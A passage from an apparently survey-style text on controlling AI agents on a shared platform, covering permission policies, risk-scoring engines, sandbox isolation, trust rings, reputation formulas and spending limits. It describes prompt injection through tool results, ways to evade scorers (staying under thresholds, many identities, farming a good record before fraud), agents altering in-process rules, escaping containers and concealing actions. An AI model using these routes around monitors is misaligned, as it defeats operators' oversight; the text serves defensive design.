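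The design is most vulnerable at the approval step. In the example, the legitimate expansion and the hostile one both come from the text of an email. If the approver refuses every expansion, the agent stops after its first step, but accepting them all leaks the inbox. Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of changes on AgentDojo needed approval. At that rate, an agent that takes 100 actions a day and proposes one change after each would ask its owner for approval about six times a day, which seems manageable. If the operator of the invented platform handled approvals instead, it would receive 60,000 requests a day and need about 125 full-time reviewers, assuming each request took a minute.

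*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises further objections. Progent checks only tool calls, so it cannot stop an attack meant to change what the agent tells its user. Its guarantees also depend on correct and complete rules, and people make mistakes when they write them. The paper also objects that hostile text in a tool result may lead the update mechanism to relax the rules, but this objection has less force against a version that requires approval for every expansion of permissions. However, nobody has to approve the first set of rules, so if the language model drafts them too broadly, the agent starts with permissions it should not have.

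### Rules that follow the path

Some harm arises only from a combination of permitted steps. Suppose the purchasing agent is allowed to read its owner's database and email suppliers because its job requires both. It reads the highest price the owner will pay, then emails a supplier to negotiate. Each step is harmless on its own, but together they may reveal the owner's negotiating position. A rule based only on the action allows both steps, and Progent might too, because both belong to the task.

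Kaptein and colleagues propose that the policy engine judge each action in the light of everything the agent has done before. They call the sequence of completed steps the path, *P* = (*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ), where each step records its type, its input and its output. A policy *j* is then a function

πⱼ(*A*, *P*ᵢ, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

in which *A* is the agent, *P*ᵢ its path so far and *s*\* the action it proposes. Σ holds facts about other agents on the platform. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. The function must always give the same result for the same inputs, so that an auditor can later reproduce the decision.

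One of their policies covers the email case. The platform labels each data source with a sensitivity, and the policy engine records the highest sensitivity the agent has read, σ_max. When the agent tries to send anything outside, the policy returns σ_max divided by the top of the scale. If the price ceiling has sensitivity 3 on a scale that ends at 4, the email scores 0 before the agent reads the ceiling and 0.75 afterwards. The operator might allow low scores, pause the agent for approval at middling ones and block the highest. For most policies, the engine can keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity and the number of steps, instead of rereading the path each time.

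Σ matters when two agents together do what neither may do alone. A bank, for instance, must keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals from its traders. If an advisory agent reads deal data and then hands a task to a trading agent, this rule may be broken even though neither agent's path contains a violation on its own. The engine can detect the problem only if it keeps a shared record of both agents' paths.

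An action may trigger several policies, and Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores as

*v*ᵢ = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − πⱼ)

The combined score equals the probability of at least one violation if the policies' risks are independent, which they often won't be. Twenty policies that each return 0.03 combine to 0.46, but if all twenty scores reflect the same small risk, the true probability could be close to 0.03. Kaptein and colleagues warn that many low scores can together block an action that no single policy would block.

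They also state that the operator's overall goal should be to maximise the expected value of completed tasks while keeping the expected number of violations within a budget *B*. If the goal were only to limit violations, the best policy engine would be one that blocks everything.

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, the company behind the reference implementation. The implementation's scores are used as indicators of severity because nobody yet has the data to calibrate them as probabilities, so a budget of 0.1 violations has no reliable meaning yet.

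The sensitivity rule is also imprecise. It checks whether the agent has read the price ceiling, not whether the email contains it, so it would also pause a message about delivery times. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) points to two systems, CaMeL and Fides, that can be more selective because they track where data comes from and restrict where it may flow. This requires the runtime to follow labels through everything the agent does. The policy engine will also miss both the database read and the email if the agent writes a script to do them and the platform counts running the script as one step.

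Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents do not plan around the policy engine. They considered this assumption reasonable for the agents of March 2026, but fragile. It looks weaker now, since Abdollahi and colleagues mention audits that found some agents had concealed their actions.

### What a memory of past requests adds

Fernandez's Agent Control Protocol (ACP) also uses history, but it counts requests and refusals and does not track data. It gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100:

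RS = min(100, *B* + *F*res + *F*ctx + *F*hist + *F*anom)

*B* depends on the kind of action, and is 0 for reading and 35 for a payment. *F*res adds at most 45 points for a sensitive or restricted resource, and *F*ctx adds points for circumstances such as an unusual hour. *F*hist and *F*anom add points for recent refusals and for repetition. Under the standard settings, ACP approves actions that score up to 39, refers those that score 40 to 69 to a person, and denies those that score higher.

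In the main experiment, one agent sent 500 requests for the same kind of transfer, each with a base score of 35. An engine with the same scoring but no memory approved all 500, while ACP approved two. From the third request, ACP added 15 points for repetition, which brought the score to 50, so it referred requests 3 to 10 to a person. From the eleventh, it added another 20 points for a high request rate and denied each request. After three denials, it automatically blocked the remaining 487.

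An engine without memory must answer identical requests identically, so its result was certain in advance. The experiment illustrates this point well but does not measure how well ACP separates harmful behaviour from harmless. Every request was valid, and an agent with 500 legitimate payments to make would have had 498 of them held up. But in the case of the agent that sends one supplier the same order forty times, a person would see the third order before it reached the supplier.

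Fernandez also compared ACP with Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine that evaluates each request separately. Open Policy Agent allowed all ten transfer requests, while ACP approved two, referred one and blocked seven. ACP first denied a request at the fourth attempt in this test and at the eleventh in the larger experiment, although the action and base score were the same, so the exact counts probably depend heavily on configuration.

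Open Policy Agent blocked the later requests once the surrounding software supplied it with a running count. Because reading and updating that count are separate steps, two requests that arrive together when only one more is allowed can both read the old count and pass. ACP avoids this by treating the decision and the update as one operation, provided its data store also guarantees that they happen as one.

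Remembering an agent's past requests can also cause false refusals. In an earlier version of ACP, eleven harmless read requests raised the score of an unrelated transfer from 50 to 70, so ACP denied a request that it should have referred to a person. The current version counts high request rates separately for each combination of agent, action and resource, and the same transfer scores 50 again. However, an agent that spreads its requests over many resources is now less likely to be noticed.

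ACP keeps its counts per agent, so a group of *N* agents gets 2*N* approvals before the denials begin. One party can exploit this on a platform that lets it create many identities. With 40 agents, the person who published more than 40 similar skills on ClawHub could have obtained 80 approvals. Fernandez also found that an adversary who knows the scoring formula can keep every request in the approved range. To detect this, a separate monitor raises an alert when the share of requests that ACP refers or denies falls unexpectedly.

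In a small test with a real model, ACP's simpler rules blocked an attack without considering past behaviour. Fernandez gave a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters a weather tool whose results contained hostile instructions. The model twice requested a transfer to the attacker, and ACP denied both requests because any transfer involving a restricted resource scores 80. ACP also denied the user's legitimate transfer of $50 for the same reason.

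ACP is unlikely to be too slow for the invented platform, which needs to handle about 12 requests a second. When ACP keeps its records in memory, each decision takes less than a microsecond. With a data store that takes 5 milliseconds to respond, it can handle about 470 requests a second.

### Where the enforcement point runs

All these rules assume that the agent can reach tools only through the enforcement point. Whether this is true depends on where the enforcement point runs.

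The easiest place to enforce permissions is inside the agent's own process. A process is a running program with its own memory, and any code inside it can normally read and change that memory. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit works this way. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) objects that the toolkit's policy engine and the agents share a single trust boundary. If an agent runs a hostile skill or its own script in that process, the code could alter the rules or call a tool directly. The paper adds that this kind of middleware may check a tool's arguments and still miss what the tool does afterwards, such as starting another program with wider access.

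Zou and colleagues quote the toolkit's description of itself as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation", so its developers chose this limit deliberately. In return, an agent's developer can add the library without changing the machine underneath and run it wherever the agent's framework runs. The library may also be enough for an agent that can only call a fixed set of well-written tools, because the model itself produces text and cannot access the process's memory. The objection applies fully to agents that write and run code, which a platform hosting strangers' agents has to expect.

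AgentKernel moves the checks into a separate layer between the agents and the operating system. This layer verifies who is acting, filters outside content before it reaches the model, labels what the agent stores in memory and controls the agent's actions. It controls actions through hooks in the operating system's kernel, the core program that manages files, memory and network connections, so the rules apply to every program that a tool starts. Zou and colleagues support the design with a security analysis and a comparison with other systems. The hooks can be no more reliable than the kernel, and an agent that gained control of the kernel could remove them.

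Nvidia's OpenShell, as Abdollahi and colleagues describe it, leaves access decisions to a separate program called a supervisor. The agent runs in a sandbox next to a small broker, which intercepts its attempts to open network connections and limits the files it can reach. The broker forwards each connection request to the supervisor, which checks it against the owner's policy, opens the connection itself and inserts the real credential. An outer barrier blocks every other route from the sandbox to the network, so an agent that gets past the broker still has to go through the supervisor.

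In a typical OpenShell installation, the sandbox and the supervisor run in two containers on the same machine, so the supervisor's independence depends on how well a container isolates what is inside it.

### Four kinds of isolation

A container is a group of ordinary processes with a restricted view of the machine's files, network and other processes. It uses the same kernel as everything else on the machine, so a fault in that kernel can expose every container.

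A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, sits between the agent and the real kernel. It handles most of the agent's system calls (the requests programs make to a kernel) itself and passes on only a few, so an attacker can reach less of the real kernel.

A small virtual machine, such as those Amazon's Firecracker creates, gives each agent its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor divides the physical machine among the virtual machines. An agent that takes over its own kernel still has to break through the hypervisor to reach other agents.

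In a hardware-isolated virtual machine, the processor and its firmware prevent even the hypervisor and the host's operating system from reading the machine's memory. A supervisor running in such a machine stays intact even if an agent takes over the host. The same protection stops the operator from reading an agent's negotiating strategy out of memory.

| Isolation | What has to be sound | Main cost |
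|---|---|---|
| Container | The whole host kernel | Small; in tests by Abdollahi and colleagues, data passed between two containers at speeds within 13% of those without containers |
| User-space kernel | The substitute kernel and the parts of the host kernel it uses | Extra work on each system call |
| Small virtual machine | The hypervisor and the host | Memory and start-up time for another kernel |
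| Hardware-isolated virtual machine | The processor, its firmware and the software inside the machine | Suitable processors and slower transfers of data |

According to Abdollahi and colleagues, agents have escaped from both containers and virtual machines in practice. Operators should therefore choose isolation assuming that some agent will eventually take control of everything inside its sandbox.

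### Airlock

Abdollahi and colleagues, of Imperial College London and Microsoft, designed Airlock on this assumption. It puts the agent in one hardware-isolated virtual machine and OpenShell's supervisor in another. The agent's machine has no network card or disk of its own. It can exchange data only with the supervisor's machine, through a virtual socket for network traffic and a virtual file system. The firmware prevents it from sharing memory with anything else. The agent holds fake credentials, which the supervisor replaces with real ones in requests to approved addresses. Even an agent that controls its own kernel therefore has no direct route to the outside and no real credentials to steal. The supervisor's machine also keeps an audit log.

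No commercial processor had the necessary Arm hardware when Abdollahi and colleagues ran their tests, so they emulated it on a small development board and call the results a best-effort approximation. They compared Airlock with a baseline that ran everything in a single machine. Sockets between Airlock's two machines carried 51–70% less data per second than sockets within the single machine, though very short messages travelled slightly faster. Most file operations slowed by at most 14%, but writes that had to reach the disk before the program could continue took 2.5 times as long.

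Much of this overhead disappears in ordinary use. Abdollahi and colleagues ran an OpenClaw agent on 12 benchmark tasks, six times in each set-up. The average task took 91.4 seconds with Airlock and 85.7 without it, an increase of 7%. Work on the local machine took a third longer, but the agent spent over 70% of its time waiting for the language model, which ran elsewhere. The 7% is a rough figure, because the number of steps varied from run to run and the tasks that used the disk most finished 4% sooner with Airlock. The team did not check whether the agent completed the tasks correctly.

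The baseline already ran inside a hardware-isolated machine, so the 7% overhead comes only from separating the supervisor from the agent. An operator who now uses plain containers would also incur the overhead of hardware isolation. Memory could matter more than speed. The prototype gave each supervisor 1 GB of memory and one of the three processor cores. At that rate, supervisors for 10,000 agents running at once would need about 10 TB of memory, although a production version might need less.

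Airlock's guarantees explicitly exclude physical attacks, faults in the processor or firmware, and attempts to make a service unavailable. An agent that colludes with the host may still be able to leak information through the timing of its operations. Airlock also does not check whether an agent's output is correct or prevent the agent from misusing a service it is allowed to use.

For the purchasing agent, the most important exclusion is misuse of permitted services. Airlock's supervisor checks the address and the type of web request, so it would treat a £180 order and an £18,000 order from the same supplier alike. Abdollahi and colleagues say that Airlock can work with rules on tool calls, such as Progent's. To make a spending rule as hard to evade as Airlock's checks, the operator would have to run the ordering tool and its policy engine outside the agent's machine too. Even then, an owner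 could use the agent to tie up a competitor's stock through orders that are each within the limit, from a supplier the agent is allowed to contact.

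## Trust levels and how an agent moves between them

Several designs use a few trust levels, each with its own set of permissions and limits. If the operator of the invented platform instead wrote separate rules for each of its 10,000 agents, its staff would struggle to keep them current or explain them to owners. With trust levels, an agent can move up for a good record or down for misbehaving without anyone rewriting its rules. In *The Agentic Trust Framework*, an open specification from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, agents gain autonomy in stages and must meet set criteria at each one.

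Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit uses four levels, called rings. *Use four execution rings instead of RBAC for runtime privilege* (Microsoft, 2026) explains why the toolkit doesn't rely on role-based access control (RBAC) for agents. RBAC gives people permissions according to their role, such as accountant or administrator. The developers kept it for human administrators, but thought a fixed role could not reflect whether an agent's action is reversible or whether trust in the agent has declined. They also wanted to avoid inventing many roles for agents. They accept that rings are coarser than roles, so the operator still needs detailed permission rules within each ring.

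An ordered scale also shows how far an agent has overstepped. In Microsoft's *Execution Sandboxing*, a tutorial for the toolkit, an agent that attempts an action one ring above its own triggers a warning, and a gap of three rings counts as critical.

### Microsoft's four rings

A lower number means more privilege, as with the protection rings in computer processors. The ring that an action needs depends mainly on whether it is reversible. Microsoft's draft specification of 17 May 2026 applies four tests in order:

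1. An administrative action needs Ring 0.
2. An irreversible action that changes something needs Ring 1.
3. An action that only reads needs Ring 3.
4. Any other action, meaning a change that is fully or partly reversible, needs Ring 2.

The platform allows an action if the agent's ring is at least as privileged as the one the action needs. Agents without a computed ring start in Ring 3.

| Ring | Most powerful actions | How an agent gets there | Default access | Tools at once |
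|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Root | Configuring the control system, imposing penalties | Never by score; a human engineer must vouch for the operation | Full | 32 |
| 1, Privileged | Irreversible changes | Score above 0.95, with consensus | Full | 16 |
| 2, Standard | Reversible changes | Score above 0.60 | Listed network addresses and granted directories | 8 |
| 3, Sandbox | Reading | Default | No network or files | 2 |

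The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the agent's reputation with environmental factors. The draft does not specify how to combine them or whose agreement counts as consensus.

The purchasing agent shows how coarse the rule is. An order needs Ring 2 if the supplier accepts cancellations and Ring 1 if all sales are final. Each action's description includes the time available to undo it, up to 24 hours, but the ring rule does not use this figure. An order that the agent can cancel for one minute therefore needs the same ring as one it can cancel for a day. Nobody can unsend an email, so emailing a question about delivery times would need Ring 1, like an irrevocable payment.

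An agent needs only Ring 3 to read data, however confidential, even though a leak can't be undone. The default settings compensate by denying Ring 3 any network access, but this also stops a new agent from comparing prices on suppliers' websites, which only involves reading.

The draft recommends demoting an agent when its score falls below the threshold for its ring. An agent in Ring 2 whose score drops from 0.62 to 0.59 would return to Ring 3, and could move back up as soon as its score passed 0.60. With the same threshold in both directions and no waiting period, an agent with a score near 0.60 may move repeatedly between the two rings.

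### Temporary elevation and the three Ring 1 thresholds

An agent can request a more privileged ring for a limited time, giving its reason and how long it needs. Elevation lasts five minutes by default and an hour at most, and an agent can have only one active elevation per session. It can never obtain Ring 0 this way. The agent needs a score of at least 0.50 for Ring 2, and at least 0.85 plus a signed approval from a sponsor for Ring 1.

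Microsoft's draft requires an agent to score above 0.95 to belong to Ring 1 permanently, and at least 0.85 to borrow Ring 1 access for up to an hour. An agent with a score of 0.90 therefore stays in Ring 2 but can request Ring 1 access to complete one irreversible order. The lower threshold makes sense for borrowing because a sponsor has approved the request and the access soon ends.

The draft lists the remaining threshold, 0.70, for the ring enforcer, the component that allows or blocks each action. But the enforcer's procedure compares only the two rings and doesn't use a score, so the threshold has no effect as written. A developer might add it as a safety floor, which would stop a Ring 1 agent that had not yet been demoted but whose score had collapsed. Using it instead of the 0.95 threshold, however, would let an agent with a score of 0.75 take irreversible actions. Microsoft's *Changelog*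 page for the toolkit had no entries in June 2026, so it does not identify a later version that resolves this.

Other documents for the toolkit differ from the draft. According to the tutorial on execution sandboxing, the public preview denies every request for elevation, so an agent there cannot temporarily move to a more privileged ring. The Japanese guide *Agent Governance Toolkit の Agent Trust によるエージェント信頼性管理*, which covers the .NET version, gives Ring 0 to agents that score 900 or more out of 1,000, although the draft prohibits assigning Ring 0 by score. Operators should therefore test the installed version before relying on the published thresholds.

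### A simple reputation formula

A trust score reduces an agent's record to a number. One standard formula uses only its count of successes *s* and failures *f*:

score = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

The result is the agent's expected success rate, assuming that every rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely before it did anything. A new agent therefore starts at 0.50. Microsoft's specification uses a different formula, but Microsoft's *TypeScript SDK* documentation mentions "Bayesian trust scoring", the family of methods this formula belongs to.

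With Microsoft's thresholds, this formula would promote newcomers far too quickly. One clean action gives a score of 0.67, enough for Ring 2. After 19 clean actions the score is 20/21, or 0.952, which is above the Ring 1 threshold. An agent that takes 100 actions a day would reach Ring 1 in under five hours. An agent that fails one action in ten has a 14% chance of completing its first 19 actions without a failure.

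The formula also reacts too slowly to failure. After 1,000 successes, one serious failure leaves the score at 1,001/1,003, or 0.998. If the purchasing agent had the same record and then sent a supplier forty duplicate orders, its score would still be 0.961. The score would fall below 0.95 only after 52 failures in a row.

The operator can slow promotion by basing it on confidence in the success rate instead of the expected value. Requiring 95% confidence that an agent succeeds more than 95% of the time raises the number of clean actions needed from 19 to 59. The response to serious failures would still be slow, because the formula counts a misspelt product name and a stolen payment credential as one failure each.

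### Weighting by severity and age

To correct this, the operator can give each failure a severity weight and let old events count for less:

score = (*S* + 1) / (*S* + *F* + 2)

*S* is the sum of the successes, each multiplied by an age factor that starts at 1 and halves every month. *F* is the same sum for failures, with each also multiplied by its severity. Suppose an agent has 1,000 recent successes and then a failure with severity 100. Its score falls to 1,001/1,102, or 0.908, so it loses Ring 1 but keeps Ring 2. If all the successes were three months old, each would count for one eighth. The same failure would then lower the score to 126/227, or 0.555, and the agent would drop to Ring 3.

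Ageing also lets an agent regain trust, because the failure counts for less over time while new successes accumulate. But the severity weight is a matter of judgement. If the operator had given the recent record a weight of 10 instead of 100, the score would be 0.989 and the agent would keep Ring 1.

Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a companion draft, uses a trust scale from 0 to 1,000 and starts new agents at 500. The score has five parts. Policy compliance and security count for 25% each, output quality for 20%, and resource efficiency and relations with other agents for 15% each. Each new signal moves its part a tenth of the way toward the signal's value, so a signal loses about nine tenths of its influence after 22 more. If an agent took 100 actions a day and each produced a signal for the same part, a violation would lose that much influence in just over five hours.

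The default settings also subtract up to 100 points for a harmful event, assuming severity runs from 0 to 1. An agent with a perfect score would fall to 900 at worst after one such event, which is still in the top tier.

By default, a score also falls by two points for every hour without a positive signal, though never below 100. Some decay is reasonable because old evidence gradually loses value, but this rule penalizes agents that work only occasionally. If an agent with 600 points sits idle while its owner closes the office for a week, it loses 336 points and ends at 264, although it has done nothing wrong. Microsoft suggests revoking credentials automatically below 300, so the agent could lose its credentials just for being idle.

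The draft on rings does not specify how to convert these points into its own score. If an operator divided them by 1,000, a newcomer would start in Ring 3 with a score of 0.50, just high enough to request a temporary move to Ring 2. Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* gives newcomers more access, placing them in a tier that typically has read access, standard API calls and permission to write data that isn't sensitive.

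### A six-state machine for telecom networks

In *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026) of the telecom equipment maker Ericsson propose waiting periods and different thresholds for losing and regaining trust. In the networks they consider, one vendor's agent calls another vendor's tools, and may keep calling a faulty tool because nobody has told it about the fault. Their scheme ranks tools rather than agents, but an operator could apply the same structure to agents.

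| State | What the tool may do | Main ways out, with default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Work under extra observation | Trusted, after at least 7 days with few anomalies; Monitored, after repeated anomalies; Revoked, after a critical violation |
| Trusted | Everything | Monitored, immediately, if an anomaly occurs and the score is below 70 |
| Monitored | Everything, under closer observation | Restricted, after at least 24 hours and below 50; Trusted, after 14 clean days and at 80 or above |
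| Restricted | Read only | Revoked, after at least 4 hours and below 20; Monitored, with the operator's approval and at 70 or above |
| Revoked | Nothing | Restricted, with approval once somebody has addressed the cause; Deregistered, when the operator confirms |
| Deregistered | Nothing | None |

A tool starts with 100 points and loses points for problems such as advice that strays from an approved baseline, access outside its permitted area and worse network performance. In Sharma and colleagues' example, a tool that recommends antenna settings receives a faulty model update. It loses 18 points because its recommendations drift, 10 for a drop in network performance and 3 for an anomaly. Its score falls to 69, and the tool becomes Monitored.

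A tool moves only one state at a time, even if one event takes its score from 80 to 20. It must spend at least 24 hours in Monitored and 4 in Restricted, so going from full trust to revocation takes at least 28 hours. If the score recovers before a waiting period ends, the machine cancels the pending demotion. These rules prevent a brief disturbance, such as planned maintenance, from cutting off a sound tool, and give people time to step in. A tool loses full trust at 70 and regains it at 80, and this gap prevents the rapid switching that Microsoft's single threshold allows.

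The delay is risky because a Monitored tool keeps all its powers. At two calls a minute, the rate in the team's simulation, agents could call a dangerous tool 2,880 times in the 24 hours before the machine restricts it. They might stop sooner if they act on the warning that accompanies each demotion. An operator can also raise the thresholds to push a tool through all the intermediate states at once, which is useful when the harm is too severe to allow a delay.

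A tool that regains admission after repeated revocations faces longer observation each time, up to 56 days instead of seven.

#### The evaluation

Sharma and colleagues simulated 15 agents and 30 tools from three vendors for 72 hours and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. With their notifications, other vendors learned of a fault after an average of 55 milliseconds, compared with three hours without any trust system. The average number of affected services before containment fell from 7.71 to 3.01.

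Most of this improvement follows from the assumptions, since Sharma and colleagues drew both delays from assumed distributions instead of measuring them in a working network. The count of affected services is also hard to interpret. They calculate it from the calls made before anyone notices the fault, but three hours at two calls a minute would be 360 calls. With simple direct links between vendors, the figure was 3.24, so their standard notifications were only slightly better than those links.

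The simulation provides little evidence for using six states. Sharma and colleagues leave a comparison with a simpler three-state machine to future work. At the default settings, the 72-hour simulation is also too short for a tool to complete its learning period or regain full trust. Sharma and colleagues report that no tool with a score above the restriction threshold was revoked, but their ordinary rules guarantee this. By a separate measure, 1.8% of tools reached the Revoked state through accumulated penalties rather than a severe fault. The figure was 4.1% without a correction that stops one fault from being counted twice.

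### What a good record cannot show

An agent's good record is much stronger evidence that its code works than that its owner is honest. If an agent has placed 1,000 small orders correctly, its code probably handles small orders well. But a hostile owner can behave well until there is enough to gain. Such an owner could place 59 honest orders of £20 for supplies the office needs anyway, so that building the record costs nothing extra, and then place a false order for £18,000. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not cover agents that deliberately manipulate their scores.

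One answer is to count only comparable actions as evidence. The operator could cap each order at twice the largest one the agent has completed without complaint. If the first order were £20, the owner would have to complete ten honest orders, worth £20,460 in all, before attempting the £18,000 fraud. The rule would also delay an honest owner who needs to furnish a new office, so the operator would need a way to approve exceptions.

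An agent's record is also weak evidence of how it will respond to prompt injection. An agent may have handled 1,000 ordinary web pages correctly and still follow the first hostile instruction it reads.

A model update creates a further problem, because the score belongs to the agent's identity while the agent's behaviour depends largely on the model. The identity record in Microsoft's draft has no field for the model's version, so an owner could replace the model and keep the old one's score. The draft includes an alert for sudden changes in behaviour, which compares the mix of actions in the last hour with that of the previous 30 days. It would probably flag a purchasing agent that started deleting files, but not one that placed its usual number of orders with worse suppliers.

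Resetting the score at every update would solve this, but it would discourage owners from installing fixes and erase evidence about them that is still relevant after the model changes. A better compromise is to keep separate records for the owner and the agent, and to keep the agent at a lower trust level after each update until it passes the admission tests again.

### Spreading blame to connected agents

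When an agent fails, others that worked with it may have received bad data or instructions. Microsoft's draft therefore also lowers the scores of agents that have interacted with the failing agent. With the default settings and a severity of 1, the failing agent loses 100 points. If direct contacts count as one step away, a second agent that has dealt with the failing agent at least 100 times loses 15 points, and a third that has dealt with the second at least 100 times loses 7.5.

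These deductions can penalize innocent agents. Suppose a popular selling agent fails after long dealings with 50 purchasing agents. All 50 lose 15 points, and any that had between 601 and 615 could drop from Ring 2 to Ring 3 if the platform converts points by dividing by 1,000. A hostile owner could also use the rule to hurt a competitor by having its own agent contact the competitor's agent often and then misbehave.

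Sharma and colleagues extend a faulty tool's penalty only to tools that depend on it, and dependence is a better reason for suspicion than contact alone. By default, a tool that directly depends on the faulty one loses half as many points as the faulty tool, and the loss halves again at each further step, up to three steps. In 200 simulated runs, this method caught 91.7% of the affected tools, but 31.7% of the tools it restricted were sound. A restricted tool normally needs the operator's approval to become Monitored and then 14 clean days to become Trusted again, although Sharma and colleagues call such mistakes self-correcting. The operator could avoid much of this harm by inspecting connected agents and lowering an agent's score only if the inspection finds a problem.

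Sharing scores between platforms would spread mistakes further. Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, an individual draft for an internet protocol, proposes that agents carry a trust score alongside their identity. But a score means little without its scale. Agents start at 500 in Microsoft's system, whereas Sharma and colleagues start tools at the maximum. They let vendors see both the score and the state, but base decisions on the state, because every vendor can understand a state such as "read only" even if each calculates scores differently.

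### Granting rights for each task

A platform can also avoid giving agents standing trust. In *The Agent Access Model*, published by Cloudflare, Silverlock proposes granting an agent rights for a single task and withdrawing them when the task ends. This extends the task-based permissions of systems such as Progent to credentials and network access.

Each kind of task has a prewritten template that lists the data the agent may read and where it may send results. When someone starts a task, the platform limits the template's permissions to those that person has, then issues a credential that expires when the task ends. The agent's rights can only shrink while the task runs.

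Silverlock illustrates this with an agent that compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers every night and posts a summary for the finance team. Once the agent requests the ledgers, the platform closes the agent's connections to the processor and to outside support, but leaves the finance channel open. The platform withholds the ledger data until every enforcement point has confirmed the change, so the agent gets no data if one doesn't respond.

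This approach avoids several weaknesses of trust scores. An agent cannot use a long run of small orders to earn the right to place a large one, a new model inherits no privileges from the old one, and one agent's failure does not lower another's score. However, someone has to write and maintain the templates, and Silverlock accepts that broad restrictions will block harmless work along with harmful work. An agent that needs a right it has lost must start a new task with fresh authorisation.

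Silverlock's model still uses past behaviour to inform the templates. The system can suggest removing a permission from future tasks if many successful tasks never use it, or adding one if a refusal keeps causing legitimate work to fail. A person reviews each suggestion, because an unused permission may exist for rare emergencies and an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

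Task-based rights suit a company that runs its own agents, because it knows their tasks and can write accurate templates. On a shared platform, the owner describes the task, and a hostile owner would ask for as many rights as possible. Silverlock limits each task to the authority of whoever starts it, but the operator still has to decide how much authority a stranger gets. The operator therefore still needs some form of standing trust, attached to the owner instead of the agent. Trust levels also suit open-ended work better, since nobody can list its steps in advance, and they give owners a reason to keep their agents well behaved.

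The operator of the invented platform can use both. It caps the purchasing agent at Ring 2, with access only to approved suppliers, and makes each purchase a separate task with the right to place one order up to a fixed price. If the agent misreads a confirmation and tries to repeat the order, the task's rights no longer cover it. An owner who wants to tie up a competitor's stock could still start forty tasks, so the operator also has to count orders across all of an owner's tasks.

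## Limits on compute, requests and spending

A resource limit caps what an agent may consume. One example is a cap on an owner's total orders across all its tasks. Operators need such limits because an agent can do harm just by repeating permitted actions.

### What agents consume

An agent uses processor time and memory on the platform's machines and sends requests to websites and other services. The tokens its model processes and generates cost money. Some agents also spend their owner's money directly. An agent that can start child agents multiplies all of this use.

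A runaway loop can use up compute, requests and money while staying within the agent's permissions. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a guide to Anthropic's hosted agents, mentions a research task that drifts into a hundred more web fetches and a coding agent that retries an unreliable test all night.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of overspending from the public issue trackers of 21 software projects for building agents. One user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, spent $235 in four days. The largest loss a single user reported was about $2,150. In another case, the overspending came from a component that observed an agent's work and sent up to 2 million tokens to its own model in one call.

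Khan added 47 related reports, such as requests for a missing budget feature, and sorted all 110 by cause. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 reports, and 11 involved agents delegating work to other agents. A second person sorted the same reports and agreed only moderately with Khan, so these counts are rough. Because Khan also searched for words such as "budget" and "runaway", the catalogue shows that overspending recurs in many projects, but not how common it is.

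### The token bucket

A token bucket limits how fast an agent can send requests. The platform gives each agent a store of tokens, which are only counters and have nothing to do with the tokens a model reads. Each request uses one token, and the platform refuses requests when none are left. The store refills at a steady rate up to a fixed capacity:

tokens available = min(capacity, old tokens + refill rate × elapsed time)

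In Microsoft's draft specification, agents in Ring 3, the lowest trust level, get 5 tokens a second and a bucket that holds 10. If such an agent has been idle long enough to fill its bucket and then sends 100 requests at once, 10 pass and 90 fail. Resubmitting those 90 at the permitted rate takes 18 seconds. In any period of *t* seconds, at most 10 + 5*t* of the agent's requests can pass, or 310 in a minute.

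| Ring | Tokens per second | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 |

These limits can prevent overload, but they are too high to catch most mistakes. Even in Ring 3, an agent could make 432,000 requests a day, while agents on the invented platform average 100 actions. A purchasing agent in Ring 2 could send a supplier the same order forty times at once without exceeding its limit.

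Oddly, if the draft's software cannot find an agent's ring in its table of rate limits, it applies the Ring 2 rate, which is four times the Ring 3 rate. For network and file access, it falls back to Ring 3, which is safer.

A rate limiter's capacity matters as much as its refill rate. Anthropic may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, according to its *Rate limits*. An agent that sends three requests in the same second can then get an error even if it sends nothing else for the rest of the minute.

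### Limits on owners, task trees and target services

Limits on individual agents do not keep the total within the platform's capacity. If all 10,000 agents on the invented platform sent 5 requests a second, the total would be 50,000 a second, compared with an average of about 12. The operator therefore also needs limits on groups of agents.

A limit per owner stops an owner from gaining capacity by starting more agents. Anthropic sets rate limits for a whole organisation and raises them automatically as the organisation builds a history of use. It says the low starting limits help protect against fraud and abuse. An owner who can open a second account can still get around a per-owner limit, so its effectiveness depends on the identity checks at admission.

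A task tree is an agent and all its descendants. If every agent may start three children, a tree with five generations of children can contain 364 agents. Microsoft's draft prevents a child from having a more privileged ring than its parent, but it gives each agent a separate token bucket. A Ring 3 parent and its 20 children could therefore send a combined 105 requests a second.

Docker's *Budget*, the documentation for spending limits in the company's agent software, describes a single allowance of money, tokens or working time that all the agents in a run share. This prevents a run from multiplying its budget by *N* by starting *N* child agents, which it could do if each agent had its own allowance.

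A limit per target service protects services outside the platform. Suppose 200 purchasing agents with different owners visit one small supplier's website, each sending 5 requests a second. No agent or owner exceeds its limit, but the supplier receives 1,000 requests a second. The operator can prevent this only by limiting the platform's total requests to that supplier.

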